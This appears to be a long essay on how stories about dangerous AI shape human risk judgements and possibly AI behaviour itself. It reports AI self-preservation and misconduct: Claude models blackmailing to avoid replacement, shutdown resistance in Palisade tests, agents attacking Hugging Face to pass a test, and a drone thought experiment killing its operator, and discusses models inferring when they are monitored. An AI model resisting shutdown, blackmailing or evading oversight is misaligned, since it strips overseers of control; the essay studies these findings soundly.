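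According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders did not think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people, could be "under the control of any one person". He recalled that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen if Musk controlled the company and died, and that Musk suggested control might pass to his children. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of such a system will most likely be very good at gaining power, and that a saint would find it very hard to reach that position.

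A mutiny could itself be a coup, because a group that seizes a ship to protect everyone from its computer also gains control of the computer. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the mutineers are rescuers or usurpers until they switch the computer off or start using it. This is a good reason to agree beforehand on who can order a halt, what evidence they need and who checks them afterwards.

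Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to powerful capabilities. Shared access makes it harder for one leader to dominate the others. It can also make a system harder to halt, because every party that can run it independently has to agree to stop.

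## How stories affect people's judgement of the risk

Voters and ministers have to estimate how likely a danger from AI is before deciding whether to act on it, and many of them have seen a film about a murderous computer. Experiments suggest that a detailed story can raise such an estimate even when the details should lower it.

### How added detail makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it can only happen if the first does. Yet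 the forecasters rated it more than three times as probable. Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 and called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy.

They found the same pattern with other events, including one they asked 245 students in Canada about. This table gives the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers).

| Event | Estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Estimate for cause and event together |
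|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely it is that both will occur. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and thinking about this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen, even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

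In the forecasters' partial defence, each of them saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. Mentioning Poland may also have reminded the second group of a danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. A story can therefore correct an oversight as well as cause an error, and a higher estimate afterwards does not show which has happened.

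Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such biases can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results support part of this. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave a higher one. When the researchers asked other students how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. The error rate also fell, to 31 per cent, when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

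That last result supports breaking the starship scenario into seven assumptions, because people seem to make fewer such errors when they have to consider the parts separately. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends a similar check on futurists, counting the details they have added to their predictions.

The first section's figure of 21 per cent is the probability that all seven assumptions hold if they are independent and each has a probability of 0.8. The result is the same without independence if each assumption has a probability of 0.8 *given that all the earlier ones hold*. For the whole plot to be as likely as not, each of these probabilities would need to be about 0.91.

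The first two assumptions, which describe the danger, would both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. This includes a 43 per cent chance that a machine has its own aim and resists being stopped, but the rest of the plot goes differently. Someone the film has persuaded may therefore be picturing one of the danger's less likely outcomes.

### Scenarios that researchers write as arguments

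Some researchers use detailed stories deliberately. The best known is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published with several co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 the company goes from fully automating its programming to building a superintelligence. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other people slow AI development and keep control.

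The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, defends the method partly by pointing to Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a similar story, "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. This supports the method, but it is a colleague's judgement of one forecast. Other people may have written equally detailed stories in 2021 that were forgotten because they were wrong.

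Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, makes a more careful claim for the method. The researchers write down a concrete course of events, wait, check how closely reality has followed it, and adjust their expectations. A film can't be tested like this because its makers haven't committed to any dates. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies the check to the story's first year and estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

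| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-year on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | By June | By October (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. The figure also depends on when they grade the predictions. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, says that valuations had been rising at 44 per cent of the predicted speed when the group graded them, but were about on trend a few months later. In August 2026, AI Futures Project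 put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

The group's own forecasts became later during 2025 and then earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

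One criticism is that a single story hides disagreement among the people who produced it. The story's writers have said that its events move faster than their median forecast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The grading, which the authors did themselves, has also been criticised. A reader commenting on their post pointed out that they had never said how often "frequently" updated models would be updated, or which company they now considered to be in the lead. The authors do flag a possible failure in their prediction that 2025 would bring no incidents in public use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", though users' prompts were partly responsible.

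Most of these predictions are about business and technical progress. A company's revenue can grow as predicted whether or not its models have hidden aims, so the good scores for 2025 do little to support the part of the story in which people lose control. Testing that part would require predictions about how AI systems behave when their aims conflict with their developers' instructions.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also contains a story, in which a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable. Sable secretly escapes its developer's control, gains money and influence, and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this as a forecast of how events will unfold. They claim to know only the outcome, much as a spectator can be sure that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

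If that is right, the conjunction fallacy is less of a problem for them than it seems. Their particular story can be very improbable even though its ending is likely, if many other routes lead to the same ending. Twenty independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a 46 per cent chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>).

The routes are not independent, though, because they all need a system that is far more capable than its opponents and doesn't share their aims. If nobody builds such a system, all twenty fail. The chess comparison assumes that the machine is the grandmaster, which is much of what sceptics dispute. It also makes the story hard to test, since the authors could answer a convincing objection to any one step by saying the machine would find another way. Kokotajlo's group took a greater risk of being proved wrong, because it published dates.

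### Multiplying the premises instead

Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad criticises, tried to estimate the risk without telling a story. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
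|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
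| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent and said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and says readers should hold them "very lightly".

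None of Carlsmith's premises requires a commander, a mutiny or a ship. Separate premises also make it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise 95 per cent likely can change that number alone, which raises the total to about 7.5 per cent. Someone more confident than Carlsmith that governments would respond to early warnings could lower the fourth number. Carlsmith expected a good number of such warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, and the incidents of 2026 may be among them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as narrower claims. One is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which experiments can test directly.

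However, a long list of premises can make a probability estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to reduce the total, even when it adds little doubt. When judging a later premise, they may also fail to imagine a world in which the earlier ones are true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, much of what now seems reassuring would have proved wrong.

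A small amount of this caution has a large effect. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities were each too low by about 15 per cent of their value, then 65 per cent should have been 75, 80 should have been 92 and 40 should have been 46. Together, these changes would double his overall estimate to about 10 per cent.

Carlsmith acknowledges these problems and adds an appendix that restates the argument twice, once with fewer premises and once in terms of things going well. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide how much an argument assumes. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions from podcast interviews and found that in 76 per cent of cases the supporting argument relied on at least one unstated premise. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47.

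A story can make a chain of events seem more likely than it is because each event explains the next, while a numbered list can have the opposite effect because it invites doubt at every step. Carlsmith was still suspicious of his own conclusion, because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought predictions of that type were usually wrong. He also noted that the friends and colleagues he discussed it with were mostly already worried about AI.

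### What surveys and experiments find about audiences

Most people see dangerous AI in films before they come across an argument about it, and this might affect their opinions. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave say that stories leave people with "synthetic experiences", which shape how they understand the real world. They reject the idea that audiences keep the facts and discard the fiction.

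Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested for such an effect in a 2018 study. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, call the weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so that science fiction would be on their minds when they gave their opinions of the weapons.

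According to their summary for the political science website Good Authority, neither the phrase "killer robots" nor answering the film questions first had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others were, especially if they had answered the film questions first. In an earlier test, Carpenter also found that the phrase made no difference, and that support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

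The summary does not give the size of these effects. With 500 people in each half, a survey like this would usually miss a shift of three or four percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The result therefore counts against a large effect from a brief reminder of science fiction, but not against a small one. The survey also could not detect an influence that almost everyone already shares, because people who have known about the Terminator since childhood may think of it without being reminded.

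The difference between heavy and light viewers is also hard to interpret, because people who already distrust machines may choose to watch more films about them. The stronger reaction among heavy viewers who answered the film questions first is better evidence of an effect, since the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But this group was only a small part of the sample, so its result is more likely to be due to chance.

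In a December 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries, commissioned by the campaign for a ban, 61 per cent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported it (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Few of Young and Carpenter's respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views on the weapons, and most raised moral or tactical worries instead. These explanations are imperfect evidence because people often do not know where their opinions came from, but they give little support to the claim that films created the opposition.

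Fiction can also make people more comfortable with a technology. In an experiment by Appel and colleagues, participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards than those who watched a different film. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting.

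Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public and found that 44 per cent had come across the uprising narrative. The survey measured how people felt about such ideas but did not show them any stories. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Of the eight hopes and fears the survey described, only the hope that AI would make life easier produced more excitement than concern. Films could have influenced these answers, but news reports and experience at work could have produced them too.

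For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before generative AI became widespread, and 30 in 2024–25, after it had. None was studying science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely each was, and separately asked what the student thought would happen.

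The students imagined bad futures easily, often drawing on films. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third of the sample used a film's title as shorthand. One described a distant negative future as "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and abstract, such as better healthcare and more security. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and worry that it could limit public debate, since people who cannot picture a good future may find it hard to work towards one.

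The students thought that milder versions of the problems in the films might occur, but they did not usually take the films as predictions. This is a more sensible use of fiction than critics of the *Terminator* comparison tend to assume. The study cannot show that science fiction caused the gap, because it had no comparison group that had grown up without these films and its young, educated sample is not typical of the public. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than a society where things go well.

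### When films reach governments and newsrooms

Films could matter by influencing a few powerful people, even if they hardly affect the average citizen. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites research finding that science fiction shaped how policymakers thought about security during the Cold War.

The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

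In this case historians can check the sequence of events, from the film to a question, an inquiry and a policy. The inquiry mattered because the government was then not relying on the plot. Kaplan also recounts that the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about insecure military computers since the 1960s, so an expert's existing warning reached a president through the film. Reagan's directive dealt with unauthorised access. The film's more memorable danger, a computer that cannot tell a game from a war, played little part in it.

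The evidence that a film influenced President Joe Biden is weaker. In October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that sinks a submarine. Reed suggested that the film gave Biden more to worry about if he had not been concerned already. But the White House had been working on AI policy before the film came out, and Reed did not identify anything in the order that came from the film, so it is unclear whether the film changed the order.

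In the third case, people mistook an invented event for a real one. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator stopped it from attacking some of them, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for the killing, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a test. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

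The drone's behaviour follows the same reasoning as Russell's coffee robot, which may be why the story was easy to believe. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect when they asked 171 students to rank possible findings about a fictional businessman under police investigation by likelihood. Half the students saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and the other half saw that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The students ranked the killing as more likely when the statement included the motive, although that version excludes killings for any other reason. Hamilton's story likewise gave the drone a clear motive for each attack, which may plausibly explain why people mistakenly believed it, but nobody has tested this on the people who read the reports.

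American officers had used the film comparison before. AsiaOne (2026) quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning technology that can make life-and-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for it. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders how the debate over autonomous weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Scharre is well placed to know how often people mention the films, but his question can't be answered directly because we can't observe a history without them.

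The most recent example is "Skynet Day", a name AsiaOne reports for 22 July 2026, when news of the attack on Hugging Face was spreading. Skynet is the military network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to protect itself. The article also compares the incident with HAL's lip-reading and with the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open doors, but says a real Skynet is not imminent. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". His team had been reading the report of the attack, so his view did not depend on the films.

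The nickname shows how people described the incident, but it isn't evidence that their beliefs or governments' actions changed. It probably helped the news spread. It also suggested a machine fighting to survive, when the agents were trying to pass a test. The *Terminator* comparison gave readers no reason to ask why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after an alarm in June.

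## How stories about dangerous AI affect AI systems

Developers train language models on much of the same fiction and commentary that shapes people's ideas about AI. Some of this text describes systems that deceive their operators or resist shutdown. Some researchers suspect that training on it makes models more likely to do the same, which would mean that writing about the danger has added to it.

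### How a story could become a habit

The hypothesis has four steps:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. To predict the next line of a story about a ship's computer, it has to pick up how such computers usually behave in stories.
2. The developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, so its expectations about how an AI behaves start to influence its own output.
3. Post-training replaces those expectations with the behaviour the developer wants, at least in situations similar to the training examples.
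4. In a situation that post-training barely covered, the model falls back on what it learned first.

Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment. It can happen without the model wanting anything or working out that survival would be useful.

An experiment on cheating gives the idea some indirect support. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers removed this wider misbehaviour by training a model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad. The wider misbehaviour seems to have depended on what the model's training text associated with cheating. The hypothesis assumes a similar influence from training text, although the experiment did not involve stories about AI.

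### Four models trained on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

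The first model trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on web text from which a filter had removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL. Those documents made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in the third model's invented documents and well in the fourth's.

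The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The bad action was always one that would help with many different aims, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, based on a passage from "AI 2027", the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

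The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effects carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. For the last column, the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
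|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to real stories, because the added documents were artificial. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. However, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, a model that answered at random or always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one position more than the other models did, so part of its higher score may come from trouble with the format rather than from an expectation that AI behaves badly.

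The bad examples raised the rate by six points on the matching questions but did not change it on the held-out questions. The six-point difference might be chance. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mix, because each model cost about $35,000, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between identical runs.

The good examples had a much larger effect, even on the held-out questions. Many of them showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, a scenario that was rare in the filtered model's training data.

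### The odd result after post-training

After post-training, the model trained on examples of bad behaviour chose the bad option 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to identify and suppress during post-training. If so, text about rebellious machines could improve a model's behaviour, provided that developers later train it not to act like them.

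This doesn't explain the results for two other models, which received the bad examples only near the end of their initial training. Before post-training, they chose the bad option 67 and 74 per cent of the time. Afterwards they still chose it 42 and 43 per cent of the time, well above the baseline, although they were trained on only about a tenth as many bad examples. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

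Real fiction appears throughout pretraining, so it more closely resembles the case that ended below the baseline. But the filtered model also did somewhat better than the unfiltered one after post-training, so ordinary text about AI may still have done some harm.

Two openly available models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, scored 8 and 13 per cent on the same questions without the added documents, so a model can get a low score without good examples. The questions are also a limited test, because choosing between two written options takes far less skill than running a company's mailbox, which models this small could not do.

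### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic's researchers worked in the other direction, starting from the blackmail that Claude models committed when they faced replacement. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes:

- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Claude had picked it up from other training, such as training to improve its abilities.
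- Safety training had left a gap, and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers now think the third explanation, a gap in safety training, largely accounts for the misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test had the model acting as an agent with tools. The researchers found that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, as did changing the model's expectations about AI without altering its later training. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, also improved its behaviour, although under the first two explanations one might have expected it to make the behaviour worse.

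That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because the reinforcement learning in this experiment used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether rewarding a model for finishing difficult programming work would encourage it to remove obstacles, including people who want to stop it.

The effect of the AI's name fits the third explanation better. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves. It may have behaved worse under another name because it relied more on its general idea of an AI.

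Kutasov and colleagues then used fiction to try to change that general idea. They had a model write stories in which an AI behaves in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

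Some of the later stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which stayed calm in difficult conversations and did not criticise itself too harshly. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

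Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. Their stories, which included *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a loyal AI companion, worked far less well than their documents about high-stakes choices. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, and the AI in their stories was often a minor character with no high-stakes choice to make. Anthropic's stories also described why the AI acted as it did, which might explain some of the difference.

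### Training on reasons

Explaining good behaviour seems to have helped more than showing it. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also included a discussion of the ethics of the choice.

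A much smaller set of examples, less similar to the test, brought the rate down further, to about 1 per cent. In these examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The set contained 3 million tokens, while a set of near-copies of the test worked equally well but contained about 85 million. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

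The fall from 22 to 3 per cent is roughly sevenfold and the fall from 22 to 1 per cent roughly twentyfold, compared with a little more than threefold for the stories and constitution documents together. The comparison is approximate because the experiments used different models and tests. Still, training on advice about somebody else's problem reduced the model's own misbehaviour, so the model must have learned more than how to act in one familiar situation.

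### What the headlines added

Kutasov and colleagues found that changing the training text changed Claude's behaviour. They attribute the original behaviour to science fiction, through which the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AI. This is an inference, because they did not remove the science fiction and retrain the model. The new stories could have improved Claude's behaviour regardless of what caused the blackmail.

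Tice and colleagues did remove text, but their filter took out news and research along with fiction. Their invented documents also included research papers and textbook chapters as well as film plots. Neither study can therefore separate the effect of science fiction from that of other writing about AI. Safety researchers have described deception and shutdown resistance in more practical detail than most novelists, so their papers are at least as plausible a source.

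Anthropic's public summary was broader than its remark about science fiction. In a post on X quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Some headlines stated this as fact, including Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, which repeated a TechCrunch headline. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and mentioned fan fiction about HAL, which the study doesn't discuss. The same article later doubts that the explanation is complete.

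### Larger models and invented ship rules

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, a second on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

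On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. This order did not hold in other tests. In most of the chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When tested as agents, the three models had similar average scores.

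The blackmail test was an exception. The good documents helped more than the bad ones, which gives some support to Anthropic's explanation. But on a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents behaved best. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may draw a model's attention to the ways an AI can go wrong, and so help it learn good behaviour later. If that is right, the subject of a story could matter more than whether its AI behaves well or badly.

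Another test used an invented setting unrelated to rebellious machines. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who obeyed a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. Both models then practised on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time, so the documents had determined what each model learned from the same examples.

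The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The first model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit only 46 per cent of the time. The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

If bad expectations are this fragile too, a little relevant training could remove much of what a model has learned from films. Good expectations would likewise offer little protection against later training that rewards bad behaviour. OpenAI's research model, for example, had been rewarded for getting round obstacles before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning such habits.

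### Imitation or calculation

The imitation account competes with the instrumental account, and the two make different predictions. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) gives the instrumental account in its simplest form, which is that a model cannot finish its task once it is turned off.

| | If models imitate text | If models reason from their aims |
|---|---|---|
| Developers remove stories about rebellious AI | Resistance falls | Little changes unless the aims change too |
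| Staying on no longer helps with the aim | Resistance continues if the scene resembles a story | Resistance stops |
| Methods | Familiar ones, such as threats and pleas | Whatever works, including methods no story describes |
| Models become more capable | Resistance depends on the text and on how much later training covers | Resistance becomes more frequent and effective as models plan further ahead, if they have aims that shutdown would frustrate |

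On the imitation account, greater capability might even help, because a better model may learn more from safety training. But it could also make things worse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, expects trouble if models begin to class themselves as superhuman AIs, because text about those seems to be far more negative than text about ordinary assistants. A model could then behave well for years and change when it began to see itself as superhuman.

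The evidence so far is mixed. The effect of the name favours imitation, because a new name doesn't make it more useful for a model to stay switched on. The blackmail test also favours imitation, because in some versions models made threats even though they had no assigned goal and their replacement would do the same work. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes a similar result from Palisade's shutdown tests, where models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. Learning this makes the scene more dramatic, but it should make no difference to a model whose only goal is to finish a set of maths problems.

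The attack on Hugging Face fits the instrumental account better than the idea that models imitate fiction. Some agents there sacrificed their own runs when that seemed useful for getting a passing score, whereas a model imitating HAL would have tried to stay on.

A model's written reasoning can't show which account is correct. When a model writes that to serve its goal it must avoid being decommissioned, it may be working this out, or it may be reproducing an argument that safety researchers have published many times. Both accounts could also be true. Stories might give a model the idea that an AI wants to survive, and the model might then plan for its survival with skills it learned from programming tasks.

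### An experiment that would tell them apart

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to vary the training text independently of how useful it is for a model to keep running. They could train models on four versions of the same text: one with all the material about AI, one without the fiction about AI, one without the non-fiction about AI, and one without either. Every model would then get the same post-training, including practice at long tasks.

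The test would also need four versions. In two of them, switching the model off would make its task fail, and in the other two, another system would finish the job equally well. In one version of each pair, the shutdown scenario would include a guilty executive and a deadline, and in the other, the shutdown would appear only as a line in a maintenance schedule.

If imitation explains the behaviour, resistance should depend mainly on the training text and how dramatic the scenario is. If the behaviour is instrumental, resistance should depend mainly on whether the task would fail, even in models trained without any fiction about AI. Comparing the two partly filtered versions would show whether science fiction is to blame, as headlines claimed. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show which influence grows with capability.

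Training three models on each of the four versions of the text, 12 in all, would cost about $420,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid. But models of that size are too weak to do realistic work as agents, and more capable ones would cost far more. Training a finished model on more documents, as OpenAI did, is cheaper, but researchers can't use it to find out what the model originally learned from stories.

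Even if developers removed every story about machines like HAL from a model's training data, the model would still learn from many texts in which people fight to stay alive. If it then resisted shutdown when this served no purpose, it might be imitating humans instead of fictional machines.

### Whether writers should keep quiet

Some readers of "AI 2027" told the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, not to describe AI takeovers in case doing so caused one. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, accepts that the effect can occur, but argues that it usually requires a very prominent prophecy and little or no later training to counteract it. The reply cites an experiment in which a model had picked up a tendency to cheat from its training text, and every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced that tendency. The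 group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues also support it.

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, has warned about the problem but called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Turner also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, which are part of the serious arguments about catastrophic risk.

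A single writer probably has very little influence on a model's character. In Tice and colleagues' study, the bad documents that raised the rate by six points came to more than 5 billion tokens, or roughly 750,000 essays of 5,000 words each. A famous story counts for more than one document because other people summarise and discuss it, but those discussions would remain even if its author stopped writing.

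Avoiding the subject would also mean that voters and officials hear less about a risk they may need to act on. Developers are much better placed than writers to deal with the problem because they choose the training text. Both Tice and colleagues and Anthropic got large improvements by adding good examples without removing the bad ones. Writers who want to help could include an AI that considers doing harm and explains why it won't, if it suits the story.

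The case for caution is stronger for technical details. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. A model could use this information whether or not it imitates villains. Researchers who publish such details, or the full text of a safety test, have good reason to ask developers to keep those pages out of training data.
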